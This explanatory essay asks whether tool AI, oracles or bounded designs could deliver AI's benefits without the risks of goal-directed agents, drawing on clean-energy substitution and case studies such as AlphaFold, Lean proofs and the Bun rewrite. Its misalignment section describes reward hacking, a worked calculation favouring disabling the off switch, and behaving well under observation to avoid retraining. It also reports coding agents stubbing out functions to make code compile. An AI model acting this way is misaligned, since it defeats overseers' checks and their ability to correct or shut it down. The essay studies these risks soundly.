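# Is there an AI counterpart to clean energy? Safe substitutes for dangerous capability

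## What does clean energy replace, and what would an AI counterpart have to replace?

Clean energy is energy from sources that release little or no carbon dioxide, chiefly solar panels, wind turbines, hydroelectric dams and nuclear reactors. It is attractive as a climate policy because people don't have to change how they use electricity. A country that replaces a coal plant with a wind farm still has power for its lights, refrigerators and trains, but without the smoke from burning coal.

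Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) appears to raise a similar problem. Many researchers expect large benefits from it, above all in science and medicine. Some of them also worry that very capable AI systems will act on goals nobody intended, with results that people cannot undo. The question is whether AI has a counterpart to the solar panel, a kind of system that supplies cures and working programs without the danger. It helps to look closely at energy first, because substitution works there for a specific reason and hardly works at all in some industries.

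### Why the swap works for electricity

A kilowatt-hour of electricity, enough to run a one-kilowatt heater for an hour, provides the same heat whether it comes from coal or sunlight. That heat is the "service", meaning what the user wants from a technology, regardless of how it is produced. Carbon dioxide is a by-product of supplying the service by burning coal. Customers never wanted it, and removing it leaves the service intact.

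The shift from fossil fuels to clean energy is well under way in electricity generation. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), an energy think tank's yearly survey, renewable sources generated 33.8% of the world's electricity in 2025 and coal 33.0%, the first time in a hundred years that renewables have led coal. Total fossil fuel generation fell by 0.2%. Solar power has grown more than tenfold in a decade and met 75% of the growth in electricity demand in 2025.

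Price explains much of this. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, puts the average cost of power at 44 US dollars per megawatt-hour (a thousand kilowatt-hours) from new solar plants and 33 from new onshore wind farms. These are levelized costs, which spread the expense of building, financing and running a plant over all the electricity it will ever produce. The solar figure has fallen by 89% since 2010. More than 90% of the large renewable plants that opened in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant could have.

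So a buyer who doesn't care about the climate now has a reason to choose the clean option. The Associated Press made the same point in December 2026 in The Energy Mix's *Renewable Energy Is Still Growing Globally, Despite Collapse of UN Climate Talks*, which attributed the continuing investment to cheap solar power and worry about imported fuel.

### Where the swap is slow or expensive

Solar and wind output varies with the weather and the time of day, and it often doesn't match demand for electricity. Engineers "firm" a solar or wind plant by adding batteries, surplus panels or a second power source until it delivers a steady supply. In *24/7 renewables*, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) modeled the cost of firming individual plants. At good sites in countries such as Brazil, India, Australia and South Africa, solar power costs as little as 29 to 39 dollars per megawatt-hour if the buyer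 takes it whenever it is produced. If the plant has to cover 95% of a constant demand over the year, the cost roughly doubles, to about 65 to 82 dollars.

The last few points of reliability cost the most. Among 252 Chinese solar projects in the same study, the cheapest could deliver firm power for 30 dollars at 90% reliability, 34 at 95%, 37 at 97% and 46 at 99%. Each percentage point adds less than a dollar between 90% and 95%, but four and a half dollars between 97% and 99%. These figures overstate the cost for a whole grid because they are calculated as if each plant had to supply steady power by itself, while on a grid, wind, dams and long power lines help make up for each other's shortfalls. The figures may also understate the cost at any one site, because the model uses a single year of weather, which may not include the long runs of dark, still days that raise costs.

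Some industries are harder to clean up. Steel and cement account for 14% of the world's direct emissions from energy use and industrial processes, according to *Demand and Supply Measures for the Steel and Cement Transition* (2025), from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The agency described the use of near-zero-emission versions as "essentially zero today" and estimated that they cost 10% to 125% more to produce. The IEA's *Breakthrough Agenda Report 2025* (2025) puts the extra cost at 75% to 150% for cement plants that capture their carbon dioxide.

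Cement makers heat limestone in a kiln to produce lime, and the same reaction releases carbon dioxide. Heating the kiln with clean electricity would not prevent this release. The hazard comes from the reaction that makes the product, so a real substitute needs either different chemistry or a device that captures the gas.

Aviation is hard for another reason. Liquid fuel stores far more energy per kilogram than a battery does, and an aircraft has to lift its own energy supply. Airlines can burn "sustainable" fuel, made from waste oils for instance, in existing engines, but their trade association, IATA (2026), expects it to make up only 0.8% of the fuel they use in 2026. Two-thirds of passengers in IATA's own survey said they would pay more to compensate for emissions, but such answers are evidently a poor guide to what the industry will buy.

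Even in electricity, clean energy took decades to reduce total fossil generation. Lempriere (2026) reported in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* that every earlier fall came from an economic crisis or another one-off shock, such as the Covid-19 pandemic. Growth in clean power caused a fall for the first time in 2025, and that fall was tiny. In Ember's data, low-carbon generation rose by 887 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) and demand rose by 849. Only the difference, 38 terawatt-hours or about 4% of the new clean power, replaced fossil power. The rest met new demand. Coal and gas still generate more than half of the world's electricity.

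Ember estimates, in figures that Lempriere quotes, that fossil generation would have been 30% higher in 2025 if wind and solar had not grown since 2000. But a substitute can be cheap, popular and fast-growing for a long time while what it is meant to replace stays about the same size.

### Four tests for a substitute

The energy record suggests four things to ask of any technology that someone offers as a safe replacement for a dangerous one.

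1. **Does it supply the same service?** Solar power does, kilowatt-hour for kilowatt-hour, until the buyer needs power at night. Then the honest comparison is with firmed solar power, at firmed prices.
2. **Does it lack the hazard?** A solar panel emits nothing as it runs. An electrically heated cement kiln still emits carbon dioxide, because the hazard was never only in the fuel.
3. **Would people choose it?** Solar power passes where it is cheaper. Clean aviation fuel, so far, does not.
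4. **Does the hazard stay away in use?** A grid that covers every calm evening by firing up gas plants brings some of the emissions back, though each wind turbine on it is as clean as promised.

There is a small literature on deliberately looking for substitutes in this way. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses low-emission energy as the model for a broader policy, in which governments and funders can reduce the risk from a dangerous technology by changing which technologies arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an earlier version of the idea in his book *Superintelligence*.

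In their online summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink and his co-authors define three classes of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology, as a carbon-capture unit modifies a coal plant. Defensive technologies reduce the risk without changing the dangerous technology; a sea wall would be an example. Substitute technologies "achieve similar benefits to a risk-increasing technology while featuring less risk".

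That wording requires only *similar* benefits and *less* risk, so a substitute may be somewhat worse at the job and still somewhat dangerous. It also covers only how well a technology does the job and how dangerous it is when sold. A technology could meet the definition but find no buyers, or become dangerous once a buyer has it, so the list above includes two further questions.

The authors say the policy as a whole requires somebody to foresee the harm and somebody to be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. They think both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. Clean energy itself started late, since coal was in use long before solar power. The journal version, Sandbrink's *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the policy, keeps the same three classes, and lists AI and synthetic biology among the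 emerging technologies it might help with.

The tests may need to be stricter for AI than for energy, because a partial substitute may help less. The harm from carbon dioxide adds up ton by ton, so replacing half of the coal plants, which avoids about half of their emissions, brings a partial benefit. The feared harm from AI may not be proportional to the number of dangerous systems. If a single sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could do irreversible damage, then replacing 90% of such systems might leave most of the danger in place.

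### Agents, tools and oracles

Most AI systems today run on a model, a program that learned its behavior from data rather than following rules that somebody wrote. A language model, for example, learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. The same model can be used in different kinds of systems, and the debate about substitutes is mostly about these kinds.

An **agent** is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to bring about an outcome. A coding agent asked to repair a program will read the files, change some of them, run the program, see what broke and try again, perhaps for hours. An agent typically consists of a model and a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, connects it to other software and turns its outputs into actions.

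**Tool AI** gives information or performs a fixed task, and leaves decisions and actions to people. For example, a program might mark possible tumors on a scan, while doctors decide whether to operate and arrange the surgery.

An **oracle** is an AI system, possibly far more capable than people, whose only output is answers to questions. It differs from a tool mainly in scope. A tumor detector does one task, while proponents of oracles envision a system that could answer nearly any question in science. One current proposal is Scientist AI, a design for a predictor that does not choose its answers for their effects.

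A **bounded design** can act, unlike a tool or an oracle, but it is built with limits on its scope, how long it runs, how hard it optimizes, or what effects it can have. A simple example is an agent that can operate one laboratory instrument for one afternoon and is connected to nothing else. In Sandbrink's scheme, a bounded design falls near the line between a substitute and a safety technology, because one way to make one is to modify an agent.

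These labels describe what a system is allowed to do, but they can hide an equally important property. **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which a system selects its outputs for the outcomes they will cause. Consider two programs that can only print one sentence a day. One forecasts the weather and prints whatever is most likely to be true. The other advises an election campaign and prints whatever is most likely to win votes. The campaign program selects sentences for their effect on the world, so it will print a false sentence if that would win more votes than a true one. Oracles built in these two ways would look the same from the outside, but only the one built like the forecaster is a plausible candidate for a safe substitute.

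### Why researchers fear capable agents with the wrong goals

**Misalignment** is a system's pursuit of outcomes that its developers and users did not intend. It does not require malice or anything like human feeling. The usual account starts with how developers train agents. In **reinforcement learning**, the system tries things, a scoring rule rewards some of the results, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. The scoring rule checks only the results, not the reasons behind them.

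Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of automatic checks. An agent that aims to write correct programs will earn the reward, but so will one that aims to get past the checks by the easiest route. As long as honest work is the easiest route, the two behave identically, so developers can't use the reward to distinguish them. They behave differently later, for example when they get permission to edit the checks.

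A wrong goal of this sort can turn from a nuisance into a danger through **instrumental goals**, which are goals that help with almost any other goal, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running and no chance if someone switches it off, and there is a 20% chance that someone will. If the agent leaves the off switch alone, its chance of finishing is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it can disable the switch with no downside, its chance is 90%. Disabling the switch is therefore the better plan whatever the task is, even if nobody gave the agent a wish to survive. To make it prefer the other plan, its designers would have to build in a separate reason to accept being switched off that outweighs the 18-point difference. The same kind of calculation favors having more money, more computing power and fewer people in a position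 to interfere.

How much harm this does depends on how capable the agent is. A weak agent with a wrong goal pursues it clumsily, so people notice and the developers retrain it. A very capable agent could work out that people will retrain it if they notice, and that behaving well under observation would therefore serve its goal better. It would then pass the tests that developers rely on. In the worst case, many such agents are running companies, laboratories and weapons by the time the problem becomes visible, and people can no longer take back control.

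Each step in this argument can be disputed. Training might produce a loose set of habits rather than a lasting goal. An agent might acquire a wrong goal that is too narrow to cause trouble. For example, a system whose only goal is to finish this afternoon's task using few resources gains very little from seizing a data center. The off-switch calculation assumes that disabling the switch takes no effort and carries no risk, but good security would add both. It is also debatable how much we can learn about far more capable agents from the small-scale incidents with deployed ones. The argument therefore does not establish that capable agents will be dangerous, but it does give a reason to take the possibility seriously before such agents are in charge of much, given how hard the outcome would be to reverse.

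The argument depends on a system being capable, selecting its outputs for their consequences, and having some way to act on the world, directly or through people who follow its advice. A substitute would not have to remove all three. Tool AI leaves the acting to people. A predictor without goals would be capable but would not select its outputs for their consequences. A bounded design lets the system act but limits how far its effects can reach.

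### One drug, found with a tool and found by an agent

Drug discovery illustrates the difference. A company might want a pill to slow down an enzyme that is overactive in a particular disease.

With tools, a chemist might enter the enzyme's sequence into a program that predicts its three-dimensional shape. She picks a pocket in that shape where a small molecule might lodge. A second program scores a million known compounds on how tightly each would bind there, and a third estimates which of the best thousand would poison the liver. She throws out some that she knows are hard to make, orders forty, and has a technician test them. Three of them slow the enzyme. She studies those three, changes her mind about the pocket, and starts another round. The programs supply most of the knowledge, but the chemist makes every decision about what to do next.

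An agent would get an instruction (find a compound that slows this enzyme and is safe to swallow), a budget, and access to a supplier and a robotic laboratory. It might call the same three programs, but it would also choose the pocket, place the orders, schedule the robot, read the results and plan the next round. It would repeat this overnight and through the weekend until it had a compound or ran out of money, and then send the chemist a report.

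Many laboratory tests of this kind measure a glow that fades as the enzyme slows, but some compounds dim the glow without affecting the enzyme. The scoring program doesn't account for this and may rank such a compound highly. The error remains until the chemist catches it, and the program does nothing to stop her. An agent whose training rewarded good test readings may instead steer the whole search toward these compounds, because they are an easy way to get good readings. It may spend the budget on them and leave the follow-up test that would expose them off the schedule. This would threaten no one outside the company, but people worry about the same pattern in a far more capable agent with a far larger budget.

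Of the four tests, the chemist's tools do fairly well on the one about hazard, at least for misalignment. Other hazards remain, since a program that predicts which molecules are poisonous will also help someone who is looking for a poison. The test about service is harder to judge because the answer depends on what the service is. If it is a molecule that slows the enzyme, the tools helped to supply it, and the chemist's decisions were part of what it took to produce it, like the batteries next to a solar farm. But if the company wanted the search done without hiring chemists, or wanted fifty such searches at once, then deciding and acting are part of the service it is paying for. The tools don't supply that part, so the case begins to look less like the coal plant and more like the cement kiln.

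Whether people would choose the tools depends on the size of that loss. An agent can work overnight, but the tools need a chemist there to use them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. For chemists with tools and agents, it could vary a good deal between kinds of work.

Users may also combine the tools into an agent. After a few months of copying scores from one program into another's order form, the chemist might write a short script that orders the top forty compounds automatically, sends them to the robot and feeds the results into the next round. She might then add a language model to choose the pocket, the only step that still needed her. The combined system would now run without her, even though each program in it is as safe as when she bought it.

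## Which benefits have come from tools, and which from agents?

The chemist is hypothetical, so her case proves little about how much of AI's real benefit has depended on agents. Several real cases are better evidence. They differ in whether the user received an answer or finished work, whether the system acted over many steps to produce it, and how easily someone could check the output. Ease of checking matters because a user who can check a result has less need to trust the system behind it.

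### Tools: proteins and storms

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. Biologists spent half a century trying to compute shapes from amino acid sequences instead, and in 2020 Google DeepMind largely succeeded with a system named AlphaFold. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) ranked AlphaFold as the biggest AI breakthrough in science up to then, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

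AlphaFold's developers trained it on protein structures that laboratories had already determined. When it receives a new protein sequence, it compares the sequence with related ones from other species. Positions that tend to change together are probably in contact in the folded protein, and the program combines many such clues into a predicted structure, with a score for how reliable each part is. It stops there, without ordering experiments or planning further steps.

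Many users never run the program. They look up stored predictions in the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, a free collection of more than 260 million structures that EMBL-EBI, a European research institute, maintains with Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind (2025) counted over 3 million users in more than 190 countries. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* put the figure at 3.4 million in 2026, when the database added complexes of proteins bound to each other. The database only returns stored answers, which makes it very unlike an agent.

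Testing a protein shape predicted by AlphaFold conclusively takes the same slow laboratory work that the prediction was supposed to save, and researchers still need that test before they rely on a structure for something like drug design. Biologists trust AlphaFold mainly because of its record on proteins whose shapes laboratories had determined but not yet published. They also have the reliability scores, which the database's operators used to keep 18 million doubtful complexes out of the main collection. If a prediction is wrong anyway, the usual harm is a failed experiment.

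AlphaFold's successors are tools too. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced in February 2026 that its system more than doubles the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how small molecules sit in proteins. In May, the research institute Biohub (2026) released the predictor ESMFold2. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that the accompanying open atlas vastly expands the known protein universe. Biohub's models can also design new proteins that bind to a chosen target, and some of these designs worked in laboratory experiments. A design is a more ambitious output than a prediction, but people still have to make and test it.

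By August 2026 Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that scientists weren't alarmed, since the system had largely done what it was built to do and outside researchers were already continuing the work. None of this shows how many treatments AlphaFold has led to. Finding a protein's shape is an early step toward a drug, and user numbers measure only how many people found that step worthwhile.

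Google DeepMind's hurricane model, described in *WeatherNext* (2026), is also a tool, though more depends on each answer. It learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms. It starts from the present state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a little later, and uses that prediction to make the next one, up to 15 days ahead. Each forecast takes less than a minute on a specialized chip, so the company produces 1,000 scenarios for each storm. Forecasters can then see what share of them bring hurricane-force winds to a given town. The model calculates each forecast in many steps but takes no action in the world between them.

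In an August 2026 *Nature* paper, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. According to the abstract, as quoted by Human Progress, the model has an advantage of a day or more in forecasting a storm's track, its strength and how far its winds reach. Google DeepMind says this gain equals about a decade of ordinary progress. In 2025 the model helped forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica, and the forecasters issued the warning themselves.

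Nobody can check a hurricane forecast before it is time to act on it. But forecasters learn how far off it was within a few days, without having to run a separate test. After enough storms, they can use their track record to judge how much weight to give the next forecast.

### Agents: three proofs and a program

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved this in 1995, in 129 pages that took other mathematicians months to verify. Mathematicians have since wanted a "formalized" version of the proof, one that a computer can check line by line. Writing one is laborious because it must include every small step that a human reader would fill in. A community project to write one began in 2024, and people expected it to take years.

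Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account. People supplied the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, but they wrote none of the mathematics. An agent would split a hard statement into easier ones and post them to a shared graph. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' plan allowed another one to three weeks to finish a major intermediate theorem, but they finished it that evening.

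Anthropic found that in the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The run succeeded only after the company moved them to the platform with the shared graph. The models have needed less of this help since then. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with general-purpose tools and no researcher steering. Their job was easier than the first team's because they started with a list of milestones and 47 lemmas (intermediate results) that the first run had proved.

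The classification of finite simple groups is a bigger theorem still. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube that leave it looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification is a complete list of them. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of 43.1 million lines.

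The work gave mathematicians a confirmation and also exposed errors in the published record, most of them minor, such as misprints and missing conditions. Another 34 departures from the record needed real attention. The most substantial was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong.

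Both theorems had human proofs to follow, but agents have also proved results that nobody had proved before. In September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents at the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern the motion of liquids and gases. The agents proved that in three dimensions the equations can "blow up", and the proof passed Lean's checks. This resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute posed in 2000.

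Outside mathematics, one of the best-documented cases is Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. Its 535,496 lines were written in Zig, a language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, and memory mistakes had caused a long series of crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, automatically prevents many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes moving the whole program to Rust in 11 days with about 64 copies of Claude running at a time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.

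The agents worked in loops. One translated a file, two others looked for faults in the translation without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents had translated all the code after about two days, but none of it worked yet. In further loops, they worked through some 16,000 compiler errors and then the failures in Bun's existing test suite, until every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

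One problem resembled the earlier example of a coding agent and its checks. Sumner had asked for code that compiles, and the agents began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which do compile. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and they stopped within hours. The agents were weak enough, and he was watching closely enough, that the mistake did little harm.

### Why mathematics is a special case

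Some answers are much easier to check than to find. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The check works equally well whether the answer came from an expert, a liar or a lucky guess.

Lean does the same for proofs. A proof in Lean is a long chain of small steps, each of which has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program at Lean's core checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. Mathematicians can therefore use the Fermat proof without knowing anything about the goals or honesty of the agents that wrote it, even if the search for the proof needed agents.

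That leaves a few things for people to look after, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) goes through them. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the blog, begins with the statement of the theorem. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. He gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero gives 0 + 0 = 0. No one could prove that version, but a different mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

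For Fermat's Last Theorem this is a small worry, because the statement is short and Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that it matches the one in Mathlib, the standard library that mathematicians maintain for Lean. The classification of finite simple groups takes more reading, because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Buzzard wrote, he hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would tend to make the theorem false and so unprovable. An expert can still read all 5,600 lines, which are about one line in 7,700 of the whole, and leave the computer to check the rest.

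A mismatch can arise without deceit. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the accompanying paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

The checking program can also have faults. Lean has had a bug that undermined the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs, which is a good reason to use more than one checker. Anthropic ran the Fermat proof through two independent checkers.

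A proof checker also doesn't show what the agents did while searching for the proof. Buzzard ran Anthropic's code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, because AI-written code could in principle delete his files. In the November repeat, Anthropic kept each agent in a sandbox without internet access and screened every command before it ran. The remaining danger therefore comes from the search, and it grows as the agents become more capable.

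Mathematicians also want things from a proof that a checker can't supply, such as an explanation they can follow or code that others can build on. The Fermat proof was not in a form that Mathlib would accept. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to using AI to formalize the whole subject, but they think a rushed effort would more likely do lasting damage than good.

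Bun's test suite is a weaker check. It contains more than a million checks, but each covers only a situation that somebody thought to test. All of them passed, yet the rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one case, a line of the Zig program both carried out an operation and confirmed that it had worked. The Rust line looked nearly identical, but Rust leaves lines of that type out of the finished product, so the operation silently stopped happening. The tests missed this accidental fault and might have missed a deliberate one too.

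### Where each test is slow

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a system can produce huge numbers of candidates and score each with negligible effort. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Laboratories have confirmed some findings from AI systems that propose hypotheses and experiments, but Zitnik describes the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as still often anecdotal.

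An agent adds less when tests are slow. Suppose a laboratory needs 12 days to test a batch of compounds and the chemist needs two more to choose the next batch. An agent that chooses instantly shortens the cycle from 14 days to 12, which makes the work about 17% faster. That is useful, but much smaller than the change from years to 11 days. To do much better, the agent would have to choose better batches or run many at once, and running more batches takes more laboratories as well as more software.

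A partly informative test can pass more bad candidates than good ones. Say that one compound in 100 works, and that a test passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 compounds, 9 good ones and 99 bad ones will pass, so a compound that passes has only about an 8% chance of working. If an agent then searches for compounds that pass, it may find more and more ways to pass the test with compounds that don't work, like the ones that dim the glow. By contrast, a proof that passes Lean's check is just as valuable if the agent tried a million others first.

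This makes the evidence from agents harder to generalize. Their successes came in mathematics and programming, where an untrusted system is easiest to use because a quick check catches most of its errors. There is no such check for a cure for a disease. An agent working on one might take over more of the decisions, and people would have to trust it more, with less evidence to go on. A trustworthy agent that ran experiments around the clock could still be very useful in medicine, and agents may have done less there so far partly because feedback is so slow.

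### How far a tool would have gone

AlphaFold and the hurricane model are the two cases where the benefits are already known to have come from tools. Each is used to answer one well-defined question repeatedly, and its developers had many solved examples to train it on. People were already in place to use the answers. Putting an agent in charge of evacuations wouldn't have improved the forecast.

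The formalizations consist of many different small questions, and somebody has to decide which to ask next. A tool that could prove any single lemma on request, but do nothing else, would leave that decision to a mathematician. If the mathematician spent one hour on each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof, working out what to ask for and fitting the reply into the whole, the job would take about 15 years of full-time work, or a year and a half for a team of ten. A shorter proof would take less time, and Martin's 1,000 agents wrote one a seventh as long. So working with the tool would have been slower, perhaps by years, but would probably have succeeded. The delay would have hurt hardly anyone, since mathematicians had accepted the theorem since 1995.

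The same calculation comes out differently for Bun. Fixing 16,000 compiler errors at five minutes each would take one engineer about eight months, before the first test ran. Sumner estimates that the whole rewrite would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, and that they couldn't have fixed or improved anything else in that time. He says they would never have done it and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. Claude did it for about $165,000 at list prices. Bun's users wanted a program that crashes less, and the slow repairs could have given them some of that. But Sumner paid to spare his team a year of work, and a tool that needs an engineer at every step can't do that.

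These cases show that AI's benefits depend on agents a good deal more in some kinds of work than in others. We can't estimate agents' share of the total benefit from them, because there are only a handful and most are ones that companies chose to publicize.

| Case | What the user received | Did the system act over many steps? | How cheap is the check? | Would a tool have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
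| AlphaFold | A predicted protein shape | No | Expensive: laboratory work for each shape | Yes, it is one |
| Hurricane model | A forecast | No | Free, but only after the storm | Yes, it is one |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A finished formal proof | Yes, for 11 days | Cheap, with a short statement to read | Yes, but slower, probably by years |
| Finite simple groups | A finished formal proof and a list of errors | Yes, for 24 days | Cheap, apart from 5,600 lines of definitions | Probably, but much slower |
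| Navier-Stokes | A new proof | Yes | Cheap, once people have read the statement | Unclear: no one had found a proof without agents |
| Bun | A rewritten program | Yes, for 11 days | Fairly cheap, but the tests missed 19 faults | No: the service was the autonomous work itself |

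## Can an AI's advice be separated from action?

The chemist's programs gave her information and left the decisions to her. In 2011 and 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that people could use even a far more capable AI this way. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to give a future superhuman AI "Friendly" goals, close enough to human ones that people would welcome the results. He thought the institute had assumed that such an AI would be an agent.

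### Karnofsky's tool

The idea appears in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), which records a call and several weeks of emails between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. If a computer could calculate how the world would look after each possible action, Karnofsky asked, why shouldn't it just report the results? He sketched a short program that works roughly like this:

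1. Turn the user's request into a rule *U* that scores outcomes.
2. For each possible action *a*, predict the outcome *f*(*a*, *D*) from a fixed body of data *D*.
3. Find the action *A* whose predicted outcome gets the highest score, *U*(*f*(*A*, *D*)).
4. Show the user *A* and its predicted consequences.

An agent could run the same first three steps and then carry out *A*. The difficult thinking happens in the steps both programs share, so in this picture the tool can be as intelligent as the agent.

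Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used Google Maps as his everyday example. The program scores routes by distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings, look at another route or ignore the screen. Nothing in the program would make it favor a misleading display. Karnofsky argued that a general AI far better than people at every relevant kind of thinking could work the same way and be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent. People could also use it to try out goals before building them into an agent.

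He argued for the safety of tools partly by pointing to the danger of agents. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if people released an all-powerful agent, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that its goals were safe. He wrote that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that a tool lets people look at each result before acting on it.

Karnofsky also answered three objections he had often heard. Some critics said that a very powerful AI would have to rewrite its own code and would become an agent in the process. He replied that people could stop the rewriting after a set number of rounds and treat the result as a new tool. Others worried that a tool would act to gather data. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend what people should collect. Still others expected people to build agents anyway to get ahead of their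 rivals. He thought this called for security measures against reckless builders, who would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendly goals.

In his emails to Tallinn, he called a tool "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted.

By the usual definition, this tool is also an oracle, since it only gives answers. Karnofsky kept the two terms apart because his tool would have no goals, whereas the oracles he had seen people discuss had them. People would have to confine such an oracle or design its goals carefully enough that it would answer helpfully.

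### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered later in 2012. His main objection was that showing someone a plan is easy to describe in English but hard to program. A plan has countless consequences, and the designers have to write a program that decides which to mention and how to explain them. To do that, they need a definition of a good explanation.

Suppose the designers define a good explanation as one that leaves the user with accurate beliefs. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will die soon whatever he does, and in despair he kills himself. The forecast was accurate, and his death got rid of the disease at no cost. The designers could instead reward good outcomes regardless of what the user believes, but then a false explanation would score well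 whenever it got the user to carry out a high-scoring plan.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the search could be a simple loop over all possible actions. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and harder problems require inventing new methods. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. To improve on human solutions to problems like that, a planner would have to do original research and write new programs.

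He also disagreed that software naturally takes the form of advice. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and high-frequency trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. But he allowed that a planning oracle might be the best design, and said that making one safe would take much the same specialists as making a safe agent.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different separations. A plan is easy to separate from its execution, because a language model's output is only text until a scaffold acts on it, and developers can leave that part of the scaffold out. Separating the choice of a plan from the choice of how to present it is harder. In Karnofsky's sketch, the search ends before the display begins, so the display can't influence which plan is chosen. Yudkowsky pictured a system that chooses the display for its effects. In today's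 language models, the same network produces both the plan and the explanation, with no boundary between them in the code.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted possible AI designs into four types, and the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarizes most of the chapter. Each type would help a health ministry with an epidemic in a different way.

| Type | What it does | In an epidemic |
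|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | Estimates how many infections a school closure would prevent |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next one | Runs the vaccination campaign that the ministry orders, then stops |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own, possibly toward long-range goals | Manages the country's public health year after year |
| Tool | Does a job without a design that aims at goals | Maps the outbreak from hospital records |

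Bostrom held that each of these types of AI could more or less do the work of the others. A genie could describe what it was about to do and wait for approval, and a ministry with an oracle could ask for a blueprint and build the thing itself. The types differ in how people would try to control them.

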